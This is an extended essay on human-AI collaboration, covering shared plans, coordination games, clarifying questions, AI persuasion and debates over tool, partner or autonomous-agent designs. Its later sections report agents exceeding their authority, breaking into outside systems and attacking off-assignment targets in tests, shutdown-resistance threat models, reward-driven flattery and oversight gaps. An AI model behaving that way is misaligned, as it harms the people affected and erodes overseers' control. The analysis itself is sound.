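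In *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?* (2012), Grosz suggested replacing Turing's imitation game with a test of collaboration, in which a computer works with a human team on a substantial task over a long period. She objected that players in Turing's game use language only to win, whereas people ordinarily use it to get something done together. By 2017 she was asking whether a computer could work on a team for a long time without the others noticing that it wasn't human or thinking it stupid, according to The Daily Texan's *Harvard professor suggests new approach to artificial intelligence*. Whether teammates think it stupid is a good test of a colleague, but requiring that they not notice it is a machine brings imitation back in. A machine that complements people should probably fail that requirement, because it would have abilities they lack. Teammates wouldn't mind working with a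 machine that had read every file in the building, even though this would quickly show that it wasn't human.

With Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University, Grosz also worked out what collaboration consists of. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, define a shared plan by what the members of a group believe and intend. They call a way of doing something a recipe. A group has a shared plan when:

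- the members believe in the same recipe, at least in outline, and know that they all do;
- each member intends that the whole job get done;
- each member intends that the others succeed in their parts;
- some member or subgroup has a plan for each part.

In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan layers his lasagna, but she does need to know if he will want the only large pan at six o'clock. Both must know in detail how they will make the dessert, and each must know that the other knows. Linguists call such shared knowledge common ground. Grosz cites research on child development which found that even a baby's pointing depends on it, because a finger pointed at a shelf means nothing unless both people understand what they are doing there.

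The third condition, that each partner intends the other's part to succeed, separates collaborating from merely staying out of the way. Two strangers in a shared kitchen could divide up the pans without caring whether the other one eats. Dan intends Kate's appetizer to succeed, so he has a reason to tell her that the mushrooms have spoiled. Partners must also keep updating each other, because their plans are incomplete most of the time. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs, for example, but not yet found a recipe.

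Grosz and Kraus concluded that collaboration "cannot be patched on" to a system and that designers must build it in from the start. Their model specifies such a system in formal logic but does not include a method for getting a machine to satisfy the specification.

### Overcooked, and what self-play leaves out

Self-play, in which an AI trains by playing against copies of itself, has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why it works less well when the other player is a partner. In their competitive example, the AI plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the AI aims for an outcome worth 8 points to both players, which depends on its partner making the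 best move. The partner makes a different move and they get 1, the worst result available. A partner's mistakes hurt both players, particularly if the AI hasn't allowed for them.

They tested this on a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it for 20 points. Some of the five kitchen layouts were so cramped that the cooks kept blocking each other, and others required them to divide the work.

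Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others within a population of varied AI partners. They trained a third kind to cook with a crude imitation of a human player, which they had built from about 16 recorded games between pairs of people on each layout. The first two kinds scored very well with partners like themselves but far worse with a simulated human. The researchers then had 60 people each play all five layouts with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human imitation did significantly better overall. They scored higher on three layouts and about the same as the best of the others on the remaining two.

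The self-play agents failed in ways that would seem rude in a person. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually kept going round in one direction, colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen they used only the top pot, and would wait for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. The agents trained with the human imitation could use either pot, and could lead or follow. Their advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because real people made up for the self-play agents' lack of social competence by learning their habits and working around them.

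Players of the cooking game *Overcooked* settle into conventions, such as always walking clockwise. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method that prepares an agent for many of these conventions. When tested with 25 human players on a ring-shaped kitchen layout, the agent scored higher on average than an expert human partner did. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and comes from a single kitchen.

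Predicting what a partner will do is different from knowing what she wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of the game with tomatoes in which one player disliked onions and gathered only tomatoes. Her partner, an agent trained on many conventions but only one goal, ignored the tomatoes in her hands and added onions, which produced a worthless soup that nobody had ordered. The agent did this because onion soup was the best choice under the scoring rules, but she was not playing for the score.

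### When asking beats acting

Researchers describe this situation as an assistance game. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine starts by assigning a probability to each goal she might have and updates these probabilities from what she says and does, so a tomato in her hand is evidence about her goal. If the machine were certain of the goal, it would have no reason to watch her or ask her questions.

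Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant to email the budget to Sam. She works with two people called Sam, and based on past messages, the assistant estimates a 90 percent chance that she means the one in accounts. Choosing the right Sam is worth 10 to both the manager and the assistant. Asking her always gets the right answer, but subtracts 1 because it interrupts her.

If the assistant only prepares a draft for her to check, a wrong guess costs 2, the time she needs to change the address. Guessing is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 9.8 on average, and asking is worth 9, so it should guess. If it sends the email itself, a wrong guess gives the budget to an outsider and costs 100. Guessing is now worth 10 − 0.1 × 100 = 0, so it should ask. In general, asking is better when

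(1 − p) × L > c

where p is the probability that the best guess is right, L is the cost of a wrong guess, and c is the cost of asking. The assistant is equally unsure which Sam she means in both cases. Only the cost of repairing a mistake has changed. When mistakes are cheap to notice and undo, a machine can ask less. Before sending the email without a question, it would need to be more than 99 percent sure.

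The rule depends on p being accurate. If the assistant computes p as 99.5 percent but is right only 90 percent of the time, it sends the email for a calculated payoff of 9.5, when the actual average is 0. The harm from asking also varies. It is small for a manager at her desk and could be enormous for a driver who has been looking at her phone when the car suddenly signals her to take over.

The usual way of training language models makes them ask too little. Developers reward each reply by how good it looks on its own, and a question rarely looks as good as an answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward. For each candidate reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The reply's reward is the average, over these imagined continuations, of

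task success − penalty for length + engagement score

A question can now earn a high reward if it leads to a better result two turns later. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes the program on the assumption that she wants everything in lower case and the common words removed. Even after she objects, its final version is wrong. CollabLLM, the model trained with the new reward, first asks which options she wants, and its program passes every test. A conventional measure of helpfulness scored the ordinary model's reply higher because it looked more complete.

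On three simulated tasks, CollabLLM did 18.5 percent better on average than the best comparison model. That is a relative gain from a low base, and on coding problems, for instance, the share solved rose from 11 percent to 13 percent. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of three assistants. Those using CollabLLM were 17.6 percent more satisfied and took 10.4 percent less time than those using the same model without the extra training. People took longest with a version that had only been told to ask questions, and one user complained that it asked "the same questions over and over".

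CollabLLM added this behaviour to a finished model, which counts a little against Grosz and Kraus's claim that collaboration has to be there from the start. The training made the model ask more often, including when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous ones and 28 percent of the clear ones, compared with 15 percent and 4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If one request in ten is ambiguous, CollabLLM would catch about 37 more ambiguities than GPT-4o in every 1,000 requests, but ask about 210 more unnecessary questions. The extra questions are worthwhile when a mistake can't be undone, as with sending an email, but not when little depends on the choice, as with picking a font. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its figures don't show how often current systems ask.

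Keeping common ground is hard for these systems too. One user of CollabLLM said it asked for information she had already given. If Dan asked Kate three times what they were making for dessert, she would reasonably doubt that they had a plan.

Repairing a misunderstanding is harder still, because someone first has to notice it. Grosz observed that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, gave its strangest answers when it had misheard a question or failed to detect that it couldn't answer. The user then has to find the error, work out how the machine interpreted her words, and explain again. This is easier if she can inspect the agent's steps and see where its interpretation differed from what she meant.

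### Why some people work better with AI

If machines are poor at modelling people, people who are good at modelling others might partly make up for it. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions alone and with an AI. It used a method from exam scoring to estimate, together, the difficulty of each question and two abilities for each person, one for solving problems alone and one for solving them with AI.

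The two abilities were distinct. People with a stronger theory of mind did better with AI but no better alone. Riedl and Weidmann also found that when a person's perspective-taking rose or fell from one moment to the next, the quality of the AI's responses changed with it. A lasting difference between people, such as education, could explain the first finding but not the second, because it doesn't change during a conversation. A plausible explanation is that people who think about what the AI has and hasn't been told give it better instructions.

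Working with GPT-4o improved people's scores by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved them by 23, a strikingly small difference. These gains are over people working alone, so they don't establish a joint advantage in the strict sense.

Theory of mind also helps teams without AI. Westby and Riedl (2023), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, estimated it from the chat messages of 145 people in 29 teams of five. Estimates from the first quarter of a team's messages explained about 8 percent of the variation in final performance, a modest share but nearly three times what the best earlier method explained. People also struggled to use what their teammates told them when many messages arrived at once, so they may have the same trouble with an AI partner that writes long messages very quickly.

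### Persuasion, flattery and company

A machine that can tell what people know and want can also use that knowledge to influence them. Cassell mentions in passing that managers teach sales and restaurant staff to build rapport because it increases sales and tips.

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), released in June and extended with a follow-up in September. It covers 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table gives the average change, in points, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

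| Human persuaders | Change they produced | Extra change produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

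In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the share donated by 6.6 percentage points, and the AI increased it by 21.3.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote, and little from charm. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had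 made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

This weakens the worry that social skill is what makes a machine persuasive, but only for the strategy that these experiments tested. In the policy debates, the researchers told the AI to persuade by giving information, and they didn't test an AI that spends months getting to know someone. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too. A single chat with a stranger is therefore a limited threat to anyone's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, which matters more for an assistant that someone talks to every day.

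Flattery needs less skill than persuasion, because the person has already supplied the opinion. Suppose a student shows an AI a weak personal statement. Honest criticism would be worth 10 to her and praise only 2, but she would rate the criticism 6 out of 10 and the praise 9. Training on her ratings teaches the AI to flatter her, and it flatters better as it gets better at reading her. CollabLLM simulates a few turns ahead, which helps only if the harm appears within those turns, rather than in a rejection letter three months later.

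Users don't always want a model to agree with them. One participant in the CollabLLM experiment complained that the ordinary model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and people were more satisfied with the version that questioned them. But the participants were paid to write on topics from a list. Someone asking whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister may want agreement much more, and some users let chatbots make such decisions for them.

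Cassell's group watched children aged 9 to 14 with autism tell stories with a virtual peer, and the children kept up a conversation far better than they did with other children. Cassell didn't want them to spend their lives talking to machines, so her group let them control the virtual peer. Each child chose what it would say to another child in the next room, watched how the conversation went, and could try again. One child began with a story without giving the listener a real choice about hearing it, then said, "I should have used more question buttons." In later role play with other children, those who had practised this way were more likely to use the skills than those taught by the school's usual method, stories with explicit rules.

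### Skill and purpose

One reply to these worries is that social competence and the purpose it serves are separate choices. Cassell's study supports this, since the same virtual peer could keep a child company indefinitely or teach her to manage without it. So do the persuasion experiments, where GPT-4o was both one of the models that argued for policies and the harmless partner in the comparison chats. The researchers changed its purpose by changing its instructions. Similarly, a developer could replace "task success" in CollabLLM's reward with "the user bought something" and use the same method to train a model to sell.

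So the choices are separate, but the user usually doesn't make them. In an assistance game, the machine's payoff is by definition the user's payoff. In a commercial product, a company decides what to reward, and the user may be unable to tell what it chose. If people can't tell whether a partner's claims are true, they are unlikely to work out its purpose from the conversation. Even a company with good intentions has to measure whether it is serving people, and it is much easier to collect ratings and time spent than to find out whether a student got into university or a child made a friend. Cassell could choose a better measure partly because she was running a study and could test the children afterwards.

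Choosing a good purpose for an AI also does nothing for the people whose jobs depended on social skill. Few would object to the fundraising AI's purpose, but its effect on donations to Save the Children was about three times that of canvassers who earned £140 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that campaigns could now use AI to replace, as well as assist, the professional persuaders they employ for text messaging. Many people have assumed that humans would keep social tasks for a long time, including comforting patients, which Brynjolfsson listed among the things radiologists do besides reading scans. The experiments took place in typed chat between strangers, and people may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

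## Tool, partner or autonomous agent: the arguments over what to build

Developers choose both what a system is for and how much it may do before a person checks its work. For example, an assistant could handle a small firm's invoices in three ways. As a tool, it copies the amounts into the accounts when the bookkeeper opens an invoice. As a partner, it flags a supplier's duplicate bill for the bookkeeper to review and drafts a letter. As an autonomous agent, it pays the bills, disputes any that look wrong and sends her a summary at the end of the month.

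Many people think developers should build tools or partners rather than autonomous agents, but they disagree about why. Some think autonomous agents are dangerous, while others think a partner would get more done. The reason matters because only some of these arguments get weaker as AI improves.

### Keeping control with people

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people give an AI system, the greater the risk to people. They describe five levels of autonomy.

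| Level | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how the program runs |
| Router | When to run a function | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to run a function | Which functions to run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Only the original request |

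At the first four levels, a developer controls what code the system can use, so she can leave out any function that contacts outsiders, but a fully autonomous agent could write that function itself.

Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. The results were mixed for some. An agent that needs less guidance can give more help, for instance, but fixing its mistakes can use up the time it saved. They found that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. Errors also accumulate over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 100-step job correctly only about 37 percent of the time.

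The paper "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and argues that people should always keep some control. Its best example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on the way and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People compared the warning systems and realised that there was no attack, whereas an automatic response could not have been undone.

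The five levels draw the boundary at writing and running new code, but what a system has access to matters at least as much. Coding agents write and run new code, often in a sealed-off environment where they can do little damage. An invoice agent restricted to three functions counts as less autonomous, but it can empty the firm's account if one of those functions sends money. Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which is a better test because it depends on whether anyone has set limits that hold. The claim of no clear benefit is also harder to defend now that so many programmers choose to use coding agents.

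Keeping a person in charge may not give that person much control either. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agents require more than a human in the loop, and examine three ways of overseeing one: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. Each has a difficulty in the invoice example. A monthly audit finds a wrong payment after the money has gone. The bookkeeper has to keep up with the agent to monitor it, and has to know what it should be doing instead to steer it.

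### An AI that explains and doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to remove AI systems' goals as well as limit their permissions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI with two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asked whether a drug would lower a patient's blood pressure, the system might answer "70 percent" and explain why, without having any goal that the drug's success could serve.

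Bengio and colleagues worry that the way developers train agents could make them dangerous. Developers reward an agent for results, but nobody knows how to specify a goal that leaves no loopholes. An agent can also learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help an agent achieve most goals, so a very capable agent might resist people who try to stop it. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how likely this is. They argue that when a possible harm is as severe as human extinction and its probability is unknown, developers should take precautions first.

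A system that only answers questions can still affect events. If it forecasts that a candidate will win easily, her supporters may not bother to vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that it answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world.

They also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block it if the risk was too high. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimates are and how bad the harm is. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the guardrail catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. Each day it would block nine harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, and let one harmful action through. One harmful action a day might be acceptable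 for an agent that processes invoices, but it would be far too many for one that runs a power station.

A person can still turn a system that answers questions into something close to an agent by asking which action would most increase her firm's profits, carrying out the answer, and asking again. Her ability to refuse at any point protects against this only if she understands what she is doing. Scientist AI is also only a research plan so far. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would get safer with more computing power, whereas current systems tend to get more deceptive, but they haven't yet shown that it could match a leading agent at useful work.

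### Why automation that nearly works makes a bad partner

The case for partners relies less on the risk of catastrophe. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) argue that automation, unlike collaboration, has to be nearly flawless. For example, nobody would accept an elevator that regularly got stuck between floors. Autor and his MIT colleagues later repeated the argument. Manyika is a senior executive at Google, so critics of the industry aren't the only people who hold this view.

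How reliable automation must be depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a lawyer with AI help reviews a contract for $200 and misses a serious problem in 0.2 percent of contracts, while the AI alone costs $5. If a missed problem costs $50,000, the lawyer's review costs $300 on average, including her mistakes, and the AI alone is cheaper only if it misses a problem in fewer than about 0.6 percent of contracts. If a missed problem costs $500, the AI alone is cheaper even if it misses a problem in about 39 percent of contracts. Autor and Manyika admit that automation isn't always better than what it replaces, and give self-checkout lines and computerised airline phone agents as examples. Their rule holds for elevators and surgery, but plenty of mediocre automation survives where mistakes are cheap or somebody else pays for them.

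Their more original claim is that a failed attempt to automate a task also produces a bad collaborator. They cite the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not reliably help radiologists. The AI, CheXpert, was built to read scans like a radiologist, but it couldn't use the medical histories and conversations that radiologists rely on. When two doctors disagree, one can point out what the other has overlooked, and they may reach a diagnosis that neither had considered. A radiologist who disagreed with CheXpert could only accept or reject its answer.

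Their more dramatic example is an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, as designed. The plane was still flyable, but the crew were startled and had little recent practice at flying by hand. They received at least nineteen warning and caution messages. The pilots put the plane into a stall and crashed, although they could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping the wings level.

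Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows the plane's direction, pitch and speed in the pilot's line of sight. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot already has her hands on the controls. Autor and Manyika report that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with the display than when an automatic system lands the plane. They don't say whether the weather was similar in both cases, which could make a big difference.

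The example shows how dangerous a sudden handover can be, but it doesn't show that autopilots were a mistake. Pilots typically use the head-up display for takeoff, approach and landing, but few passengers would want a crew to fly by hand all night across the Atlantic. To judge the autopilot, we would also have to count the accidents it prevented.

Autor and Manyika compare imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon, which is not a first step towards jumping all the way. But their article includes a counterexample, since driverless taxis now operate in some cities after years in which cars could drive themselves only some of the time. The comparison works better when the unfinished system is already in control of the task and people have stopped practising it.

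### Whether a different kind of intelligence is a complement

Acemoglu argues that AI should be built as a partner because human and machine intelligence differ in kind. He makes this case in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (July 2026), which the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026) published in translation. People learn from a few examples, form hypotheses, imagine what would follow, try them out and watch what others do. AI models learn from enormous amounts of data and are far better than people at finding patterns in it. Acemoglu therefore thinks it is futile to make one imitate the other and natural to combine them, much as Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak combined design and engineering at Apple. For example, an AI could predict which students are about to struggle, and the teacher could decide how to help them.

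However, two things can be very different and still be substitutes. Acemoglu's own example of non-human intelligence is the calculator. Observatories and engineering firms used to employ rooms full of people to do arithmetic, and calculating machines replaced them because they worked differently. Wozniak, by contrast, needed Jobs because the company needed both design and engineering. The differences between people and AI are a reason to combine them only if the task needs something that the person has and the AI lacks.

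Acemoglu's more important premise is that AI will lack such things for a long time. If it can't do every task in a job, he reasons, it has to complement the person who does the rest. Two years before the essay, he estimated that by about 2030 AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks making up about 20 percent of US economic work. He also estimated that firms would actually automate about a quarter of this within ten years, which gave him his widely quoted figure of 5 percent. He calls it a guess and admits that models have since improved much faster than he and many others expected, though he has seen few applications that transform how firms work.

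He also writes that AI models can't yet learn by trial and error or from other people in real time. Coding agents already use trial and error in a limited way when they run a test, see it fail and change the program.

### Work that a person can follow

Unger and Narayanan want researchers to change AI systems instead of waiting to see what the systems can't do. They call most current AI "black box" because developers judge it by its final output. They propose "white-box agents" that show their sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate work, so that a person can intervene in a single step. For example, a lawyer who sees that an agent assumed the wrong contract date can correct the date without rejecting the whole memo.

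Developers need what Unger and Narayanan call process traces to build such agents. These are records of how people do a job from beginning to end. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings might produce a new one in the same style, but it couldn't take a student through the sketches and revisions, because its training data included none.

Unger and Narayanan illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the ones and zeros that the computer runs. In a world without open-source software, developers might have trained coding agents to produce binaries directly. A programmer would get a working program that she couldn't read, learn from or easily change. Unger and Narayanan think programmers would find this world dystopian, and that such agents would replace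 them rather than make them more capable. They think most other professions are in roughly this position now, and want to give those professions the equivalent of source code.

Source code makes programming the field where AI's work is easiest to inspect, but agents have also taken over more work there than in any other field. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. Readable work lets a programmer stay involved, but it also lets a company check an agent's output and then trust the agent with more. Unger and Narayanan see the same problem in training data, since records of how people work could train either a partner or a replacement. Companies are rushing to collect these records, mostly to build better black boxes, and Meta has collected them from its own employees.

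It also matters whether the visible steps are the ones that produced the answer. Source code is reliable in this way because the computer runs a direct translation of it. But a medical AI's list of reasons for a diagnosis might be a plausible story added afterwards. The review by Berger and colleagues suggested that explanations may do harm when people never learn which answers were right. White-box work will probably be most useful to a lawyer or doctor when she can check it against something else, such as a cited case or a test result.

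Unger and Narayanan also want agents to respond quickly enough for a person to work alongside them. Developers of autonomous agents have less reason to care about speed, since nobody is waiting for the next step.

Two papers on the design of these systems add that the person and the agent need a shared picture of the work. According to *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (2025), most agent systems either ask users to set out a rigid workflow in advance or leave them watching the agent carry out its own. But professionals often discover what the problem is only while working on it. *Human Agent Framework* (2025) therefore argues that the missing piece is a representation of goals, steps and dependencies that both sides can change, not AI capability. If an architect decided halfway through a project that a house should face south, an agent acting as a partner could identify which drawings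 were now out of date. Such a representation is close to the shared plan that Grosz and Kraus described in 1996, and it would be useful however capable the agent became.

### Why agents might displace tools anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks agents will outcompete tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he responds to the proposal that developers could avoid the dangers of agents by building only systems that make predictions and leave every action to a person. His first objection is economic. An agent is better at getting things done because it doesn't have to wait for someone to read its advice and act on it. A firm whose agent reorders stock within a second of a price change will beat a firm whose manager approves orders hours later.

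His other objection is that agents will also be better at thinking. To answer a hard question well, a system has to choose what to read, which experiment to run, how long to keep working and when to use another program. These are actions, and a system can learn to choose them well the same way it learns to play a game. If he is right, a developer who removes a system's ability to act also makes its answers worse.

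Evidence from the last few years mostly supports Branwen. The best systems for answering difficult questions now search the web, run code and check results before they reply. Bengio and colleagues argue that this requires less agency than Branwen thinks, because a system that only estimates probabilities could still design good experiments by predicting what each one would reveal. How much agency is needed is still unsettled, and it is probably the most important technical question in the dispute. If Branwen is right, people who stick to tools will have to accept worse answers as well as slower action.

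Branwen doesn't celebrate his prediction. He argues that restricting AI to tools is an unstable way to stay safe, because anyone who breaks the restriction gains an advantage.

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), they call the choice between agents that replace workers and tools that assist them a false one. They argue that agents that can do whole jobs will be so useful that someone is bound to build them. They point out that inventors have often made the same discovery independently, and that isolated civilisations developed many of the same technologies. They also argue that a country that refused to automate would fall behind its competitors. They think full automation is desirable because it would bring enormous growth, better medicine and higher living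 standards.

The claim that fully autonomous agents are inevitable is stronger about their invention than about their use. France and Germany both learned how to build nuclear reactors, but France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. AI developers can also hold back, at least for a time. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model after the model failed internal safety tests. A delay of months is poor evidence that anyone could hold back for decades, particularly if a rival doesn't wait. But even if someone is certain to build fully autonomous agents, people still have to decide which jobs to give them, how soon, and with what limits.

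Even if full automation is inevitable, that doesn't make it good. To show that it is desirable, Mechanize's founders would have to compare it with the best alternative, not with a world without AI. If AI built as a tool or partner could find most of the same cures, those cures can't be counted as a benefit of full autonomy. The founders' best reply is Branwen's claim that agents will find cures that slower or less capable systems would miss, so their case that full automation is desirable depends partly on his prediction.

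### How far agents could be trusted in 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long tasks take skilled people and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warned that it has too few long tasks to measure anything above 16 hours reliably. A correction in March had already lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

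A 50 percent success rate is far too low for an elevator, so we need to know what length of task an agent can complete almost every time. For a rough estimate, assume that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task. If *h* is the length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

0.5^(t/h)

With *h* at 16 hours, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take about five hours and 99 percent of the time on tasks that take about 14 minutes. This supports Autor and Manyika, because an agent can look ready to replace someone for two working days but be dependable only on tasks that take about a quarter of an hour.

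The gap may not last long. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of task AI can complete with 80 percent success, as measured by METR, was doubling every 4.2 months. If the length at 99 percent success doubled at the same pace, it would grow from 14 minutes to an eight-hour day in a little under two years. The trend could slow down. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained technical problems with clear measures of success, whereas a manager's day consists largely of unclear requests from other people. Still, Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 that AI probably wouldn't be ready for full automation in any meaningful sense for most of the next decade, and their prediction looks less safe for programming now than it did then.

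AI companies' own figures show rapid progress too. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the trend is more informative than the exact number. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene, so by that measure the intern was often working as a partner.

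*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a less favourable result from an outside test, in which agents worked on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers is a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the result makes sense, because an agent can run a program to find out whether it works, but there is no similar test of whether a finding is interesting or an experiment answers the question. Leaving the engineering to agents and those judgments to people is much the same division of labour that Licklider proposed.

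Agents also exceeded their authority several times in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. One of those organisations was Hugging Face, an AI platform.

Acemoglu and the economist Joshua Gans draw different conclusions from these incidents in Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. Acemoglu suspects that the agents did what their training rewarded, following measures of success that nobody could specify completely. He calls this "distorted intelligence" and expects such systems to malfunction more often as people demand more from them. Gans replies that an agent can be both distorted and extremely capable, a combination that AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about.

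Acemoglu and Gans also disagree about the remedy. Acemoglu would confine AI to safe uses and treat it rather like a laboratory pathogen. Gans objects that such restrictions would have prevented most of the ways people use AI today, and would leave experimentation to a few large organisations. He would rather let people try things and deal with the problems afterwards, as we do with other people and their distortions. That approach is reasonable for an assistant that drafts letters but much less so for an agent that can break into a hospital's computers, because we can't undo some harms, and we can usually identify and stop a person more easily than thousands of copies of a program.

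### What changes as systems improve

The argument that AI isn't reliable enough will stop holding at different times in different jobs. It will probably fail first where mistakes do little harm or a test catches them, and last where a mistake does serious harm and nobody discovers it for years. A human partner can also stop being useful before the AI is perfect. Once a person's corrections do more harm than good, as happened in chess, reliability becomes a reason to remove that person.

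Sudden handovers from an automated system to a person become more dangerous as the system improves, until it no longer needs human backup. A pilot whose autopilot fails once a month stays in practice, but one whose autopilot fails once in ten years may never have dealt with a failure and will trust the autopilot more. This is a reason either to keep people properly involved or to improve the system until it needs no human backup, and to spend as little time as possible between those two stages.

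Better performance doesn't remove the safety argument, since an agent with the wrong goal can do more damage if it is good at achieving it. METR's task lengths don't show whether an agent is safe, because it may complete a task by doing something that nobody authorised. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in September 2026. The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Developers could in principle solve this problem by learning to give agents the right goals and to verify that they have them. Until then, the case for firm limits gets stronger as agents improve, but so does the temptation to remove them, because each hour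 an agent waits for approval wastes more useful work.

Some reasons for keeping a person in charge would hold even if an agent made no mistakes. The owner of the small firm may want to pay a struggling supplier early because he helped her when she started out. An agent could learn to predict this and pay him without asking her. She might welcome its help with her other bills and still want to make that decision herself.

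## How AI changes the value of human work

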